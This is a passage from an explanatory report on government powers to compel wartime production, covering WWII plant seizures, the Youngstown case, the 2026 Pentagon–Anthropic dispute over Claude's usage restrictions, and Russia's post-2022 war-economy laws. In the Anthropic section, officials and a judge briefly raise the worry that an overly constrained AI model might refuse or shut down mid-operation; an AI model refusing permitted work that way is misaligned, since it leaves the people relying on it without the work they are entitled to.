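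Compulsion probably helped most where wages and patriotism were least effective at attracting and keeping workers, such as on remote construction sites, in unpleasant jobs like iron founding, and in places where workers kept leaving. It did much less to relieve the shortage of skilled labor, the main constraint in the first year, because an order could move a toolmaker to a more urgent factory, but training a new one took years.

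### What governments can do now

Title I of the DPA excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to assign people to jobs, but it can still affect workers indirectly. A rated order can require an electrical contractor to put a missile plant ahead of an office building. The contractor would then send its electricians to the plant, though any of them could quit for a better offer.

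Other American laws do not fill this gap. The power to draft men expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president can ask a court to halt a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety, but the act does not allow courts to make an individual work against his will.

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, but the Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory service. In 1916 it upheld a Florida law that required men to work on roads several days a year, and in 1918 it upheld the military draft. It has never decided whether Congress could conscript civilians to work in factories.

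Britain has also given up most of its wartime approach. Its Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but these cannot ban strikes or require military service. Industrial conscription would almost certainly need another act of Parliament.

Weapons production and data centers need some of the same scarce workers. Shipyards and munitions plants need welders, machinists, pipefitters and electricians. Data centers also need large numbers of electricians and pipefitters, as well as cooling technicians. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so the people who could wire a new explosives plant next year are mostly already working, many of them on data centers that can pay very well.

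A government that cannot direct those electricians to war work can outbid the data centers for them, split the work into simpler tasks as Britain did, or reduce the competing demand. The War Production Board reduced demand in April 1942 by stopping most nonessential construction, which freed builders for war projects. A president today could try something similar by using the DPA to allocate scarce transformers and switchgear, if he made the findings the act requires for controlling a civilian market. Electricians on the delayed projects would need other work, and a weapons plant could hire them if it paid enough and was close enough to their homes.

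## Compelling a firm that refuses

A company that runs a weapons plant usually has to accept a rated order, although an electrician can turn down a job there. Few companies object, because the work pays and the law protects them from liability to customers whose orders they delay. Officials need stronger methods when a company rejects the terms of an order or when a dispute with its workers stops production.

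The mildest method is for an official to threaten the company with what will happen if it refuses. Until the official acts on the threat, a court usually has nothing to review. The next step is a mandatory order under Title I of the DPA. If the company ignores the order, the government can ask a federal judge to enforce it, and defying the judge is contempt of court. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for willfully disobeying the DPA order, but the fine is trivial for a large company and a conviction doesn't get the goods made. The harshest method is seizure, in which the government takes possession of a plant and runs it, usually with the same workers and most of the same managers.

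### Plant seizures in the Second World War

The conscription law of September 1940 let the president place an order with any company able to make what the armed forces needed. If the company refused the order, refused to give it priority, or refused to charge a reasonable price, the president could take over its plant. The owner was entitled to fair compensation. Whoever was responsible for the refusal faced up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

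This law did not cover strikes, because a company whose workers had walked out had not refused anything. In June 1943, after a series of coal strikes, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act let the president seize any plant or mine useful to the war effort if a labor dispute interrupted its work, and it made encouraging a strike at a seized plant a crime. The government had to return the plant within 60 days after it was running efficiently again.

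On June 5, 1941, workers at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike for higher pay while a federal board was still considering their case. On June 9 President Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant, citing his general powers as president. About 2,500 soldiers cleared the picket lines, and draft officials moved to cancel the deferments of men who stayed on strike. Most of the workforce was back within days. The Army returned the plant on July 2, and the workers soon got a large raise.

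Production resumed quickly because the strike was the only thing stopping it. The machines and materials were ready, and the managers welcomed the soldiers.

Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order retailer, is a better test of what happens when the managers are the ones refusing. In 1944 the War Labor Board told the company to extend its union contract until its workers could vote on whether to keep the union. The chairman, Sewell Avery, refused, and the workers struck on April 12. On April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the company's Chicago properties. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. The strikers returned to work at about the time of the takeover. The union won its vote on May 9, and the government gave the business back the same day.

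Avery still rejected the board's terms. In late December Roosevelt sent the Army into Ward properties in seven cities, where the company's executives gave it little cooperation. A district judge ruled in January 1945 that the seizure was illegal because a retailer did not "produce" anything. The Army stayed while the government appealed, and an appeals court reversed the ruling in June. Avery had still not given in when the Army left that October, after the war had ended.

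Soldiers could therefore take possession of a business in a day or two, even if its owner objected. Getting useful work from it was easy when managers cooperated, and Ward was fairly simple to run without them. An aircraft plant would have been much harder to run if its engineers and buyers had refused to help.

### Truman and the steel mills

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry. The steelworkers wanted a raise, and in March a federal wage board recommended one. The companies refused to pay it unless they could raise prices by more than the government's price controllers thought justified. On April 8, hours before a strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills. The companies' own managers kept running the mills.

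Truman relied on his general authority as president and commander in chief. Three available statutes might have helped, but each was slower or less attractive.

| Law | What it offered | Why Truman did not use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taft-Hartley Act, 1947 | A court order halting a strike for 80 days | The union had already postponed its strike for 99 days at his request, and he had vetoed the act when Congress passed it |
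| Selective Service Act, 1948 | Seizure of a plant that failed to fill a government order | Officials would first have had to place orders and wait for the mills to miss them |
| Title II of the DPA, 1950 | The taking of property needed for defense | Government lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome and slow |

The companies went to court within hours. On April 29 District Judge David Pine ruled against the seizure. An appeals court suspended his order the next day, so the mills stayed in government hands while the Supreme Court heard the case. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had acted unlawfully. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. The justices in the majority gave weight to Congress's rejection in 1947 of a seizure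 power for labor disputes.

The seizure had lasted 55 days. The steelworkers then struck for 53 days, and Truman still did not use the Taft-Hartley Act.

Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes his own authority and everything Congress can delegate. A rated order for shells under Title I belongs here.
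2. **Congress has been silent.** The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." The outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. **Congress has ruled the action out, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb," and he wins only if the Constitution gives him the matter alone. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

(Jackson had defended the seizure at Inglewood as Roosevelt's attorney general. In 1952 he listed ways in which the two cases differed, and added that his earlier advocacy would not bind him as a judge.)

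A president in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to find a statute that fits, even one with awkward steps. If Title I expires, a new compulsory order would fall outside Jackson's strongest category unless the president can base it on another law. The president could try the industrial provision of the 1948 Selective Service Act, which is still in force and allows seizure after a refusal. But it covers articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, so it fits artillery shells much better than a commercial AI model.

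### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important recent test of compulsion involved Anthropic, an American company whose AI model, Claude, has been used by U.S. defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each strike. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between the company and the government arose.

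In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

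Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The Pentagon never issued a DPA order.

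A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier that might compromise its computer systems. Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar purposes. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

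#### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued mainly that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations it carries out. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to the company's restrictions, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He worried that the company might alter a future version of the model to reflect its own moral judgments. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation illegal, accepted that such a supplier could be a single point of failure.

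Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model already in use.

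If the Pentagon could not accept the terms, it had a good reason to change suppliers. That reason is much weaker for a contractor that makes boots for the Army and uses Claude for its accounts. The concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in that respect than its competitors'.

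#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the two statutes have different rules for judicial review.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocks the government-wide ban, the bar on contractors and one designation | 17 |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation | 30 |
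| August 27 | Lin makes a final ruling, mostly for Anthropic | 171 |
| September 25 | The Washington court upholds the other designation, 2 to 1 | 200 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks all the active judges of that court to rehear the case | 218 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which involves an adversary who might sabotage a system. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She rejected one claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority for the government-wide ban, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

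The D.C. Circuit considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Katsas took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. At the May hearing, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

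The disagreement is partly about how to read the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. Anthropic says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

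For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures. The rehearing request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

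### What Title I can make a company supply

No court has decided whether Hegseth could have carried out his DPA threat. Both of the Title I powers, priorities and allocation, might apply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legality of an order depends on exactly what it demands. (He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he published this analysis before the designation.)

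| Demand | Government's best argument | Company's best argument | Government's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority access to Claude as sold | This is the ordinary use of Title I | Little, if the terms stay the same | Strong |
| The same model without the usage restrictions | The product is unchanged, and the president can set conditions | The restrictions are part of the service, and nobody can buy it without them | Uncertain |
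| A retrained model without safety limits | The DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology | This is a new product, which the law does not clearly let the president demand | Weak |

#### Existing products on new terms

Priority access would put the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of other customers'. Agencies already use rated orders for software and computer services, so this would be fairly routine.

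Removing the restrictions, which is what the Pentagon actually demanded, is the hard case. The restrictions were purely contractual, so the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Suppliers can ordinarily reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet their regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power probably favors the government, although he agrees with the lawyer Charlie Bullock that neither side has a sure case.

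The main weakness in the government's position is that it has rarely used that power since the Korean War, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented. Rationing aluminum in 1951 also differs considerably from telling a company which uses of its software it must permit.

#### Products a company does not make

Baker's work is even more relevant to retraining. He notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have read the DPA as letting them make a company accept contracts for things it doesn't normally supply. He thinks the text doesn't grant that power, and that if Congress meant to grant it, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

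The *major questions doctrine* supports his reading. Courts applying it expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of great economic or political importance that an agency or president claims. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three justices, saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national-security laws. He also treated the lack of historical precedent as a sign that the president had exceeded his authority.

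The doctrine threatens some Title I orders more than others. Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents direct private companies, so a challenge to priority access would probably fail. An order to build a new model has much less support in the statute's text and history.

The closest precedent for retraining comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones under the All Writs Act, an old law that fills gaps in courts' procedures. One magistrate judge refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The DPA would give the government a better starting point because it explicitly grants the power to compel. But judges might still hesitate to make a company build something it considers fundamentally opposed to its own product.

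Retraining also raises a First Amendment question. If deciding how a model should respond is an editorial choice, an order to remove the model's limits could force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that using algorithms to select what users see is sometimes protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle reaches. Lin's First Amendment ruling does not settle this question, because it concerned punishment for Amodei's public statements and not the content of Claude's training.

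The same legal questions would arise with physical goods. A forge that makes axles might have to put an Army axle order first. Forcing it to accept an order for missile cases, which it has never made, would require the broad reading that Baker rejects. In a rapid buildout, the government would probably want many such conversions, and it would do better to pay for them under Title III than to rely on a disputed power.

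### How long a lawsuit could hold up an order

A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a DPA order. A company that disobeys while it waits for a ruling risks prosecution, so Rozenshtein and Bullock expect it to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. A judge can sometimes grant one within days. Federal court rules normally limit a restraining order to 14 days, which the judge can extend by another 14. The judge may then issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case.

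The delay depends mostly on what the courts do in those first weeks. The estimates below use the steel and Anthropic cases as guides.

| What the courts do | How long they hold up the order |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse to intervene before a final ruling | No delay |
| Grant a temporary restraining order only | Up to 14 days, or 28 with an extension |
| Grant an injunction that a higher court quickly suspends | A day to a few weeks |
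| Grant an injunction that stays in force | About two to seven months, or longer with appeals |

The two-month figure is roughly the time the steel case took from Truman's order to the Supreme Court's decision. The seven-month figure allows for the 200 days the Washington court took in 2026, even after agreeing to hurry. A company can block a national-security measure for a long time. Lin's injunction had lasted more than five months when she made it permanent.

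Courts are less likely to grant an early pause in wartime. In April 2026 the Washington judges left the designation in force even though they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing one company's financial losses against judicial control of military AI purchases "during an active military conflict."

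An order for priority access would therefore probably face no delay. A judge might or might not pause an order to remove contractual restrictions. Without a pause, the Pentagon could use its existing copies of Claude for the disputed purposes the same day, because no one would have to build anything. An order to retrain the model would be the most likely to meet an injunction, and the retraining itself would also take time.

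Retraining takes computers, time and people who know how the model works, and Title I could not stop those people from resigning. Seizure would not solve this problem either. The Army could restart the Inglewood plant because the aircraft workers returned to the same jobs. A government that seized an AI laboratory after its researchers had left would have the models and computers but few people able to retrain the models.

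### Why a threat can work without an order

Officials can threaten to use the DPA without choosing between these legal theories or defending one in court. The company still has to plan for the reading of the law that is worst for it, and its customers and investors start worrying immediately. Baker writes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. When Hegseth made his threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Their reasons may have been commercial, but their agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

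The measures Hegseth did take show how quickly a company can lose business. Before Lin's injunction on March 26, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company expecting losses on that scale might give in even if its lawyers were confident of winning in court.

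Threats can also weaken the government's position. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth had to carry out one of his threats or back down. His DPA threat then became evidence against him. Lin wrote that using the DPA would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger days later.

How well a threat works depends heavily on how much a company needs the government's business. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which was small compared with its commercial sales. A forge that sells nearly everything it makes to military contractors would find it much harder to refuse.

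## How Russia put its economy under war law after 2022

Russia adopted several emergency production powers after it invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, though it never declared war and officials called the invasion a "special military operation." Under one of these powers, a manager who repeatedly refuses a mandatory defense contract has faced four to eight years in prison since September 2022, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's State Duma introduces concepts of mobilisation and wartime in Criminal Code* (2022). By comparison, an American company that defies a rated order risks a fine too small to matter much to its finances.

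### Legal steps without a declaration of war

Russia already had some of these powers. A 2012 law required certain sole suppliers and dominant producers to accept defense contracts, and a 2002 law allowed changes to working hours under martial law. But martial law was not in force, and a military operation abroad gave the government no legal basis for changing labor rules at home. *Peculiarities of Labor Relations Regulation amid Imposition of Martial Law* (Paramonova, 2024) gives this gap as one reason for the new laws.

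| Date | Legal step | Days after the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 25, 2022 | A law obliges major banks to lend to defense companies on the state's terms | 1 |
| July 14 | President Vladimir Putin signs two laws on special economic measures | 140 |
| July 25 | The two laws take effect | 151 |
| August 13 | New overtime and leave rules take effect at selected defense plants | 170 |
| September 24 | Failing or refusing a defense order becomes a separate crime | 212 |
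| October 19 | Putin declares martial law in four annexed regions and sets readiness levels elsewhere | 237 |
| October 21 | He creates a Coordination Council for military supplies | 239 |
| December 30 | He orders 14 munitions companies into the state corporation Rostec | 309 |

Parliament caused little of the delay between the invasion and the new laws. The Kremlin submitted the two main bills in June. The lower house gave them first approval on July 5 (Trevelyan, 2022, *Duma gives first approval to laws moving Russia towards war economy*) and passed them the next day. They took effect on July 25 (Pepeliaev Group, 2022, *New developments in legislation on special economic measures*), 151 days after the invasion. Most of that time passed before the Kremlin submitted the bills, probably because it had expected a short campaign.

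The laws let the government introduce "special economic measures" during an operation abroad. Lidings' *Special economic measures*, a law firm's summary, and OSW's *Russia* (2022), from a Polish research center, describe the main ones:

- Companies of any ownership may not refuse contracts to supply the operation.
- State buyers can skip competitive tenders and change the quantities in contracts they have already signed.
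- The government can reopen *mobilization capacity*, meaning production lines that factories keep idle for a major war, and release materials from state reserves.
- It can set special rules for overtime, night work, weekends and leave at particular plants.

In practice the labor rules were narrower than those of a general mobilization, which is what OSW thought these powers amounted to. They applied to defense companies on a secret list kept by the industry ministry. A listed company could require overtime, though some workers, such as those caring for sick relatives, had to agree in writing. It could also postpone a worker's vacation without consent if a state contract was late or at risk, but had to grant the time off within 18 months of the end of the working year. Unlike the British orders of 1941, the rules did not stop anyone from quitting.

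The October decrees were broader and legally weaker. In the newly annexed regions, officials could confiscate property and make people work for defense. The decrees placed the rest of Russia under three levels of readiness, with the strictest in Crimea and near the Ukrainian border. At every level, governors could take measures to meet the armed forces' needs. Meduza's *Forced labor, property seizures, and travel restrictions* (2022) concluded that this broke the 2002 law, which forbids the harsher martial-law measures in places not under martial law.

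The Coordination Council probably mattered more to factories. It put the prime minister in charge of 19 people, including the defense and finance ministers and the heads of the security services. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Through pandemic to war* (2022) reports that Putin adapted it from the body that had run Russia's COVID-19 response. Russia.Post reported that every region had an operations headquarters within two days of the decree on readiness levels. Most of these people had learned to work together during the pandemic, which was a large advantage over the American boards of 1917 and 1940.

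The December transfer of 14 munitions companies was more a reorganization than a seizure, since several already belonged to the state. Private owners have lost plants through the courts. In February 2024, for example, a court gave the state the Chelyabinsk Electrometallurgical Plant, a large producer of alloys for steelmaking. Prosecutors had argued that its privatization in the 1990s was illegal, a claim that did not require the emergency laws.

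### How an order reaches a plant

The *state defense order* is the government's program of military purchases. The defense ministry signs contracts with lead companies, which sign their own with suppliers. *On the issue of the technique of qualification of crimes* (Nasibulin, 2025) lists the features that distinguish these contracts, including an identification number for the state contract and a separate bank account. The accounts were in use before the war, and *Overview of recent changes in the regulatory and legal framework* (Luchinina, 2018) discusses the problems they caused for small suppliers.

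A separate account lets the state see whether a company spends an advance on the contract it was meant for. Spending it on something else can lead to prison. In July 2025 a Moscow court sentenced the former head of a construction company to five and a half years for using advances to lease vehicles that his contracts did not mention. He said that the vehicles, which included at least three BMWs, were for work.

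The state also controls defense prices. Since July 2022, suppliers have faced fines of up to 500,000 rubles if they do not justify their prices when a customer asks, according to a notice from FAS Russia, the competition regulator, *За отказ обосновать цену на оборонную продукцию для производителей и поставщиков* (2022). The Treasury checks companies' cost estimates before it releases money. Its head said these checks had prevented about 200 billion rubles of unjustified spending, according to Business Magazine's *Treasury*.

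Reuters' *Why the boss of a Russian defence factory set fire to himself* (2025) describes how these controls affected Volna, a Moscow company that made electronic modules for the equipment connecting tank crews' headsets to their radios. Before the war it produced at most 5,000 a year. In September 2022 it signed contracts to deliver more than 50,000 modules within a year to Luch, a manufacturer partly owned by Rostec. It received advances of about 80 percent on some contracts, hired staff and automated part of its production.

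By April 2023 Volna was behind its production plan. A minority shareholder wrote to Rostec and the security service to report this, because he feared criminal liability if he kept quiet. Inspections followed, and Volna's director, Vladimir Arsenyev, said they disrupted the work. In September 2023 the defense ministry cut the price of the modules by nearly half, arguing that automation had made them cheaper to produce.

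Volna stopped production for six weeks and went to court. A judge found that the ministry's decision had disrupted the 2024 defense order for equipment the army badly needed. Luch blamed Volna for late deliveries, which Arsenyev denied. Luch eventually designed its own modules. In July 2024 Arsenyev set himself on fire in Red Square. He survived, and the company still operates, with far fewer orders.

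The price cut follows from Russia's long-standing practice of pricing weapons at cost plus a markup of perhaps 5 to 15 percent, according to a source in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The barren barrels* (2022). Suppose a module costs 100 rubles to make and sells for 110. If new machines cut the cost to 55 rubles and the markup stays at 10 percent, the price falls to 60.5 rubles and the profit falls from 10 rubles to 5.5. The factory would have to sell nearly twice as many modules to earn the same profit, even before paying for the machines. A government that wants much higher output should let the supplier keep at least some of the savings.

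A law of February 25, 2022, requires banks to lend to companies that are short of cash. The government had introduced the bill in December 2021, before the invasion. *Russia's Hidden War Debt*, a report by a former investment banker published by Navigating Russia, explains that the state sets the size and length of the loans and decides which companies qualify. Banks had reportedly become reluctant to lend to arms makers after losing money on earlier loans to them.

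Senior officials also pressure manufacturers in person. In March 2023 former president Dmitry Medvedev, who leads a group that monitors arms production, read factory managers a wartime telegram in which Stalin warned that those who failed to deliver would be "smashed like criminals." Sergei Shoigu, then defense minister, toured plants in early 2024 and publicly criticized an artillery factory's chief designer over delays.

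### What factories delivered

*Military Production in Russia Before and After the Start of the War* (Cooper, 2024) is the most careful public account of output through 2023. It relies heavily on official statements, which Cooper considers sometimes misleading but rarely invented. They can mislead mainly because the ministry has counted new, modernized and repaired equipment together since 2022.

| Equipment | Before the invasion | 2023 | What the 2023 figure covers |
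| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | About 240 (2021) | 1,530 | About 1,200 were old tanks that plants had repaired |
| Other armored vehicles | No comparable figure | 2,518 | New, modernized and repaired |
| Artillery and missile systems | 551 (2020) | More than 4,250 | Probably includes many restored guns |
| Drones | Fewer than 1,000 (2020) | More than 20,000 | Almost certainly leaves out small first-person-view drones |
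| Military helicopters | 48 (2021) | Up to 125 | One analyst's estimate |

Tank deliveries rose more than sixfold in two years, but most of the increase came from tanks taken out of storage. The two main tank factories produced only about 350 new and modernized tanks in 2023, compared with a planned 240 in 2021, of which 70 were new. Estimates of how many new tanks the largest factory, Uralvagonzavod, could build in a year range from 200 to 600, and Cooper doubts the higher figure.

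Estimates for shells vary even more. In January 2023 Russian military commentators suggested that Russia was making or refurbishing about 300,000 artillery rounds a year. By early 2024 NATO officials put output at about three million a year. The two estimates may differ in the calibers they cover or in how they count refurbished shells, so they don't show that production rose tenfold. Individual plants reported smaller increases. A large producer of shells and bombs in Dzerzhinsk claimed that its output rose fivefold in a year, and one in Biysk claimed three and a half times its 2022 output after adding about 300 machine tools and 1,600 workers.

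Russia keeps most missile production figures secret. Cooper found no production total for the Kalibr cruise missile, but the main maker of artillery rockets reported that new capacity had allowed it to increase output fourfold in 2023. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making more than 100 long-range missiles of all types a month.

### From the first law to higher output

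The July 2022 laws are the best starting point for measuring how long output took to rise, because the February law concerned only lending. That time depended on what a plant already had.

| Starting position | Example | Time from the July 2022 laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working production line | The Kurgan armored vehicle plant starts six-day weeks of 12-hour shifts | One to two months |
| The same line after more hiring and repair work | Kurgan makes 95 percent of its whole 2022 output in six months | Just under a year |
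| Stored tanks | Annual deliveries rise from about 425 to 1,530 | 6 to 17 months |
| Fast-growing drone production | Output passes 20,000 a year | 6 to 17 months |
| New explosives capacity | A Biysk plant is still building facilities to double its output | More than 20 months |

The ranges for tanks and drones are wide because the ministry reports annual totals. Deliveries of armored vehicles began rising in the second half of 2022, so the physical lag was probably three to six months for repaired equipment and about a year for shells and drones in quantity.

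Even these times slightly understate how long the expansion took, because some of it started before the war. Rostec had opened a workshop for shell casings in 2021 and was already building an automated shell assembly plant, due by 2023. Each was supposed to raise its factory's output by 150 percent. Cooper wonders whether someone had told Rostec that more capacity would be useful.

### How much did the laws do?

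Idle Soviet-era capacity was probably Russia's largest advantage. One Russian specialist estimated that munitions plants held more than 70 percent of their capacity in reserve for a major war. A plant using 30 percent of its lines could in principle more than triple its output without a new building, which is close to what several plants reported. The reserve was expensive to maintain because many plants could not make a profit with most of their lines idle, so the state had to support them for decades. Some of the equipment was also very old.

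The July laws helped by letting the government use this reserve. In December 2022 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said recent measures let defense contractors reopen mobilization capacity in part or in full. That is different from forcing an unwilling company to produce. Most of the large arms makers were state-owned, so Putin could replace their managers without any special law.

The duty to accept contracts mattered more for private suppliers. OSW found that these companies had avoided defense work because of paperwork, security rules, low profits and difficulty getting paid. By May 2024, about 850 civilian companies were involved in military production. Some may have joined because they could no longer refuse, but defense orders were also growing quickly while sanctions hurt other business. Arms purchases rose by 600 to 700 billion rubles in 2022, according to an official cited in the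 Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Military Industry Forecast 2023-2025* (2023).

The effect of the overtime rules is just as hard to separate from the effect of pay. By the end of 2022, workers at large defense plants in the Sverdlovsk region were working six days a week, up to 12 hours a day. That is a maximum of 72 hours a week, 80 percent more than a standard 40. Cooper writes that workers had little choice but also earned more for it. Because they could quit, a plant that relied on the rules alone would soon have lost people to better-paying employers.

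Some analysts think compulsion did more harm than good. Mathieu Boulegue of the London think tank Chatham House told Reuters that centralized decisions and rigid rules were hurting companies' ability to innovate and modernize. Rostec dismissed talk of industry decline as "propaganda myths." The production figures support Rostec on quantity but don't show that companies were innovating, because repairing a 50-year-old tank requires very little innovation.

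Punishing people did not reliably speed up deliveries. By September 2023 courts had convicted at least 39 employees of KBP, which makes most of Russia's precision weapons for the front, of delaying defense orders, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Last chance saloon* (2023). The army was still waiting for a guided missile that KBP had planned to start delivering in 2022. Fear of prosecution can also slow a factory down, as the shareholder's letters about Volna show. People who could be prosecuted for staying silent report every late order, and the resulting inspections take time from the staff trying to catch up.

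Much of what reached the front depended on foreign supplies. China's share of Russia's imported machine tools rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2022, as imports from countries that had imposed sanctions fell. Factories assembled small drones largely from Chinese parts. Iran supplied Shahed attack drones from 2022 and helped Russia start producing them itself. North Korea began shipping shells in 2023, millions of them by outside estimates, and Russian production law played no part in making them.

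Replacing Western suppliers also caused trouble. Court records in The Insider's *Frozen accounts, fake parts, failed deliveries* describe suppliers suing each other over faulty components, often Chinese copies sold as Western originals. A legal order to deliver on time does not help a factory that receives fake parts. Some foreign banks closed the accounts of companies that exported to Russia.

Money, idle plants and stored weapons seem to explain most of Russia's early rise in output. Wartime laws made these easier to use and may have brought the increase forward by some months. A country without Soviet-era plants and weapons stocks could pass the same laws and get much less from them.

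### The costs by 2025 and 2026

Russia ran short of workers almost immediately. In the autumn of 2022 the army called up about 300,000 men while arms plants were adding shifts, and it later offered large bonuses to volunteers. Unemployment fell below 3 percent. Military production also displaced civilian production. Uralvagonzavod built fewer railroad freight cars because it had moved some capacity to tanks and armored vehicles.

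Borrowing rose even faster than wages. Corporate debt grew by 36.6 trillion rubles, or 71 percent, between mid-2022 and November 2024. Navigating Russia argues that state-directed war loans drove much of this growth, noting that debt in war-related industries grew 2.7 times as fast as in others. The total is only an upper limit on war lending, because companies also borrowed for civilian projects and to replace foreign loans. Inflation reached about 10 percent, and the central bank raised its main interest rate to a record 21 percent in late 2024. It began cutting the rate in June 2025, but the rate was still 16 percent at the end of that year, which is very high for a manufacturer borrowing to buy new machines.

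The directed loans shielded some defense companies from those rates but exposed them and their banks to the risk that the war ends and the ministry cancels its orders. A supplier that expanded for the war would still owe the money. The Defense Plant Corporation spared American firms this risk by owning the factories itself, but Russia has left much of the debt with the companies.

Russia's stored equipment is also finite. In February 2024, analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought Russia could sustain its losses for another two to three years, possibly longer. The two-year mark passed in early 2026. As usable old tanks run out, deliveries will depend more on the few hundred new ones factories can build each year.

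The number of criminal cases over defense orders has also risen. The New Times counted cases that reached the courts, including bribery and fraud cases.

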